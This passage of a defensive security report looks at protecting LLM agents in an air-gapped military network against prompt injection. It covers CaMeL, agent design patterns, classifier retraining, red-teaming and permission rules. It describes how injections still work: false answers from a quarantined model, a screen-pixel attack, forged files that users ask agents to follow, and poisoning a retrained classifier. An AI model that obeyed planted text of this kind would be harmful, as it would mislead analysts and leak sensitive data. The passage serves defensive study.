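Secrets can also leak through a program's decisions. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it. If a secret causes the program to skip a change, the unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL leaves it untagged. An attacker needs a suitable program and a way to see the result, so this leak matters less inside an air-gapped enclave than on the internet.

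Agents that operate a screen by clicking are harder to protect than agents that call defined tools. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an attack that altered screen pixels got past the strongest checks. Those checks also raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

CaMeL normally checks its policies while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before the agent calls any tool. Two of the researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Their software works out the paths the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as a rule that an agent may not cut a computer off from the network until the incident response team approves. If it finds one, it sends a description of the problem to the planning model, which tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.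 An authorizing official could still find it useful, because the conditions in an ATO could become rules that the software checks on every task.

### Least privilege and other design patterns

A command that can't install CaMeL can still apply least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agent in the port case could run under a temporary account that can open only the sixty selected documents and one output folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simple version for tools, in which the model lists the tools it needs at the start and ordinary software disables the rest.

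"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends six designs that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the user pastes in planted text |
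| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any documents | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the poisoned document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another reads and has none | Falsify the text that the reading model returns |
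| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify the data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Plant text in the documents that the system retrieves |

All of these designs make an agent less flexible. Most prevent the contents of documents from determining what the agent does next, so an analyst cannot ask it to follow up anything interesting it finds in them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. A command could offer two agents, a restricted one for foreign documents and a flexible one that reads only material the command's own staff wrote.

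### Attacks that these designs don't stop

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* explains that under a dual-LLM design, an injection can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. An injection in the translator's note could make the quarantined model report that the new port will serve only fishing boats. The program would save that sentence in the summary without breaking any rule.

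An attacker could also publish a newsletter that lies about the port, but analysts already have methods for judging unreliable sources. A hidden instruction is worse because the summary may attribute to a document something that its visible text doesn't contain. The system can link each claim to its source, so that the analyst can see that the claim about fishing boats comes from a single newsletter. Summarizing each document separately also keeps the hidden instruction from altering what the agent writes about the other fifty-nine documents. But a model that joins the summaries into readable prose has to read all of them, including the false one.

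Another attack succeeds when the user tells the agent to follow a document. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. They report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind.

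Armed forces often have legitimate reasons to let an agent follow instructions in a document. For example, a clerk may ask it to update a delivery schedule as an attached order directs. The model can't tell a good forgery from a real order by its wording, but ordinary software can check the order's digital signature, or the clerk can phone the headquarters named on it to confirm that it's real.

### Keeping a local classifier current

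An administrator can install an open-weight classifier, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, on a local server, where it can score documents for prompt injection indefinitely without an internet connection. But it will miss more attacks as attackers find new methods, unless someone retrains it.

The enclave may have only one or two captured attacks to train on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied a similar problem with jailbreaks. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants per method. They then retrained a small classifier on the variants and on harmless requests. The success rate of attacks using the same methods fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The retrained classifier refused few additional harmless requests.

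The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 12 per cent with no variants and about 1.3 per cent with the full set. Peng and colleagues used open-weight Llama models to write the variants and classify requests, so an enclave could run the same process without a vendor.

They also had a language model write filter rules that match patterns in text. Rules written from one example of each attack method cut the success rate of those methods more than fifteenfold, but did much worse than the retrained classifier on altered attacks. In the port case, a pattern rule could give the engineer some protection on the first day while she prepares the training data.

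She would have to adapt the method, because a jailbreak is usually a whole request, while the translator's note is one paragraph in a long newsletter. The classifier should probably score documents in short sections. The harmless examples should include many genuine translators' notes, and she should keep some variants out of the training set for testing. If the official has approved classifier updates in advance, she can install the new classifier as soon as it passes the tests.

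Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about rapid retraining may find ways to exploit it. For example, an attacker could plant crude injections in documents laid out like field reports, hoping that the retrained classifier will block real field reports. Testing the classifier on recent, genuine reports before installation would reveal this. Because at least one attack has to happen before anyone can learn from it, rapid retraining suits attacks that do limited damage each time, and is a poor main defence for an agent whose first mistake could reveal a convoy's route.

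Later work has made retraining more continuous. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) used small updates to adapt a classifier to new jailbreaks in a median of two training steps, but the classifier learned more slowly when attackers encoded their requests or wrote them in Zulu. *COPA* (2026) applies the idea to prompt injection and aims to preserve resistance to earlier attacks while the system learns to resist new ones. *CAITLYN* (2026) uses AI agents to turn missed injections into new defences, and tests this on attacks such as altered supplier contact details. If an enclave let agents write its defences, a person would still need to approve each defence, because the agents have to read the attacks and could be manipulated by them.

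### Safeguards with customer-held logs

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a way to divide this work between customer and vendor. Customers can keep the activity logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a period of traffic and send any warnings straight to the customer, whose staff review them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates the announcement to 1 September 2026.

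The service as it stands would not solve the port problem. Anthropic designed it to detect serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and signs of stolen credentials. It runs through commercial clouds, and in the announcement Anthropic doesn't offer it for disconnected networks.

The arrangement could still be a model for a classified cloud region. The vendor could supply an injection detector that runs entirely inside the enclave, while cleared government staff hold the logs and read the warnings. Anthropic also argues that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so a detector has to keep records for a while and compare them. Detecting a campaign that plants similar text in several offices' files requires the same comparison.

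### Red-teaming inside the enclave

The command needs new attacks to test its system with, so that it can find weaknesses before an attacker does. It can't use GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, because OpenAI keeps it internal to stop attackers from using it. The command therefore needs another attacking model or a set of attacks from the vendor or a government tester.

An ordinary model with suitable instructions can write injections, though less well than a model trained to write them, such as GPT-Red. When OpenAI tested GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with such instructions on ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens. A local test with an ordinary model will therefore miss some attacks. It can still show which of two versions of an agent resists injections better, or whether a settings change has made the agent easier to hijack.

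*WARD* (2026) combines testing with retraining for agents that use web pages. An automated attacker looks for text that gets past a classifier, the classifier trains on the text that succeeds, and the attacker tries again. An enclave with spare computers could run a similar loop overnight, attacking a copy of its agent with invented files. The enclave would have to keep those files out of the live document store, because a working agent might retrieve one and obey it.

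A supplied test set takes much less effort, which suits a two-person team on a ship. But its attacks become familiar, especially if the team also uses them for training, so the supplier should send new ones regularly. If 300 new attacks all fail, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of attacks of that kind would succeed, but the result is only weak evidence about other kinds.

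### Tying permissions to the age of a version

An authorizing official could write a rule into the ATO that an agent loses permissions as its model version falls behind or fails new tests. This rule is inferred from the evidence on frozen versions and is not an established US requirement. The intervals below are only illustrations.

| Status of the version | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Passes current tests, and no more resistant version is available | Search approved folders, write files and send messages that a person has confirmed |
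| A more resistant version has been available for 90 days | Search and write, but not send |
| A more resistant version has been available for 180 days | Read documents the user selects and write one summary |
| Fails a new test, at any age | Lose the tool that the attack used until a fix passes |

The main argument for the rule is that fake chain-of-thought attacks, which almost always worked on GPT-5.1, usually failed on GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent still running GPT-5.1 would be so easy to hijack that it should not keep the permissions it had when it was new. Tests alone might not show this, because a local team can only test attacks it knows about. The age limit covers some of the attacks the team doesn't know about.

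Newer versions are not always more resistant, so the official shouldn't start counting at every vendor release. The command could have 30 days from each release to compare the new version with the old one on the same attacks. If the new version did no better, the old one would keep its permissions. If nobody ran the comparison, the count would start anyway, so the command couldn't keep those permissions by avoiding the test.

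Because the rule could remove a tool in the middle of an operation, the official could allow an extension of, say, two weeks if the commander gives a written reason and a person confirms every use of the tool. Removing permissions should otherwise be automatic, and restoring them should require a test result.

Agents built like CaMeL could keep their tools for longer than other agents, because planted text can't add actions to their plans. Their summaries need just as much checking, since planted text may be just as likely to distort what an old quarantined model writes.
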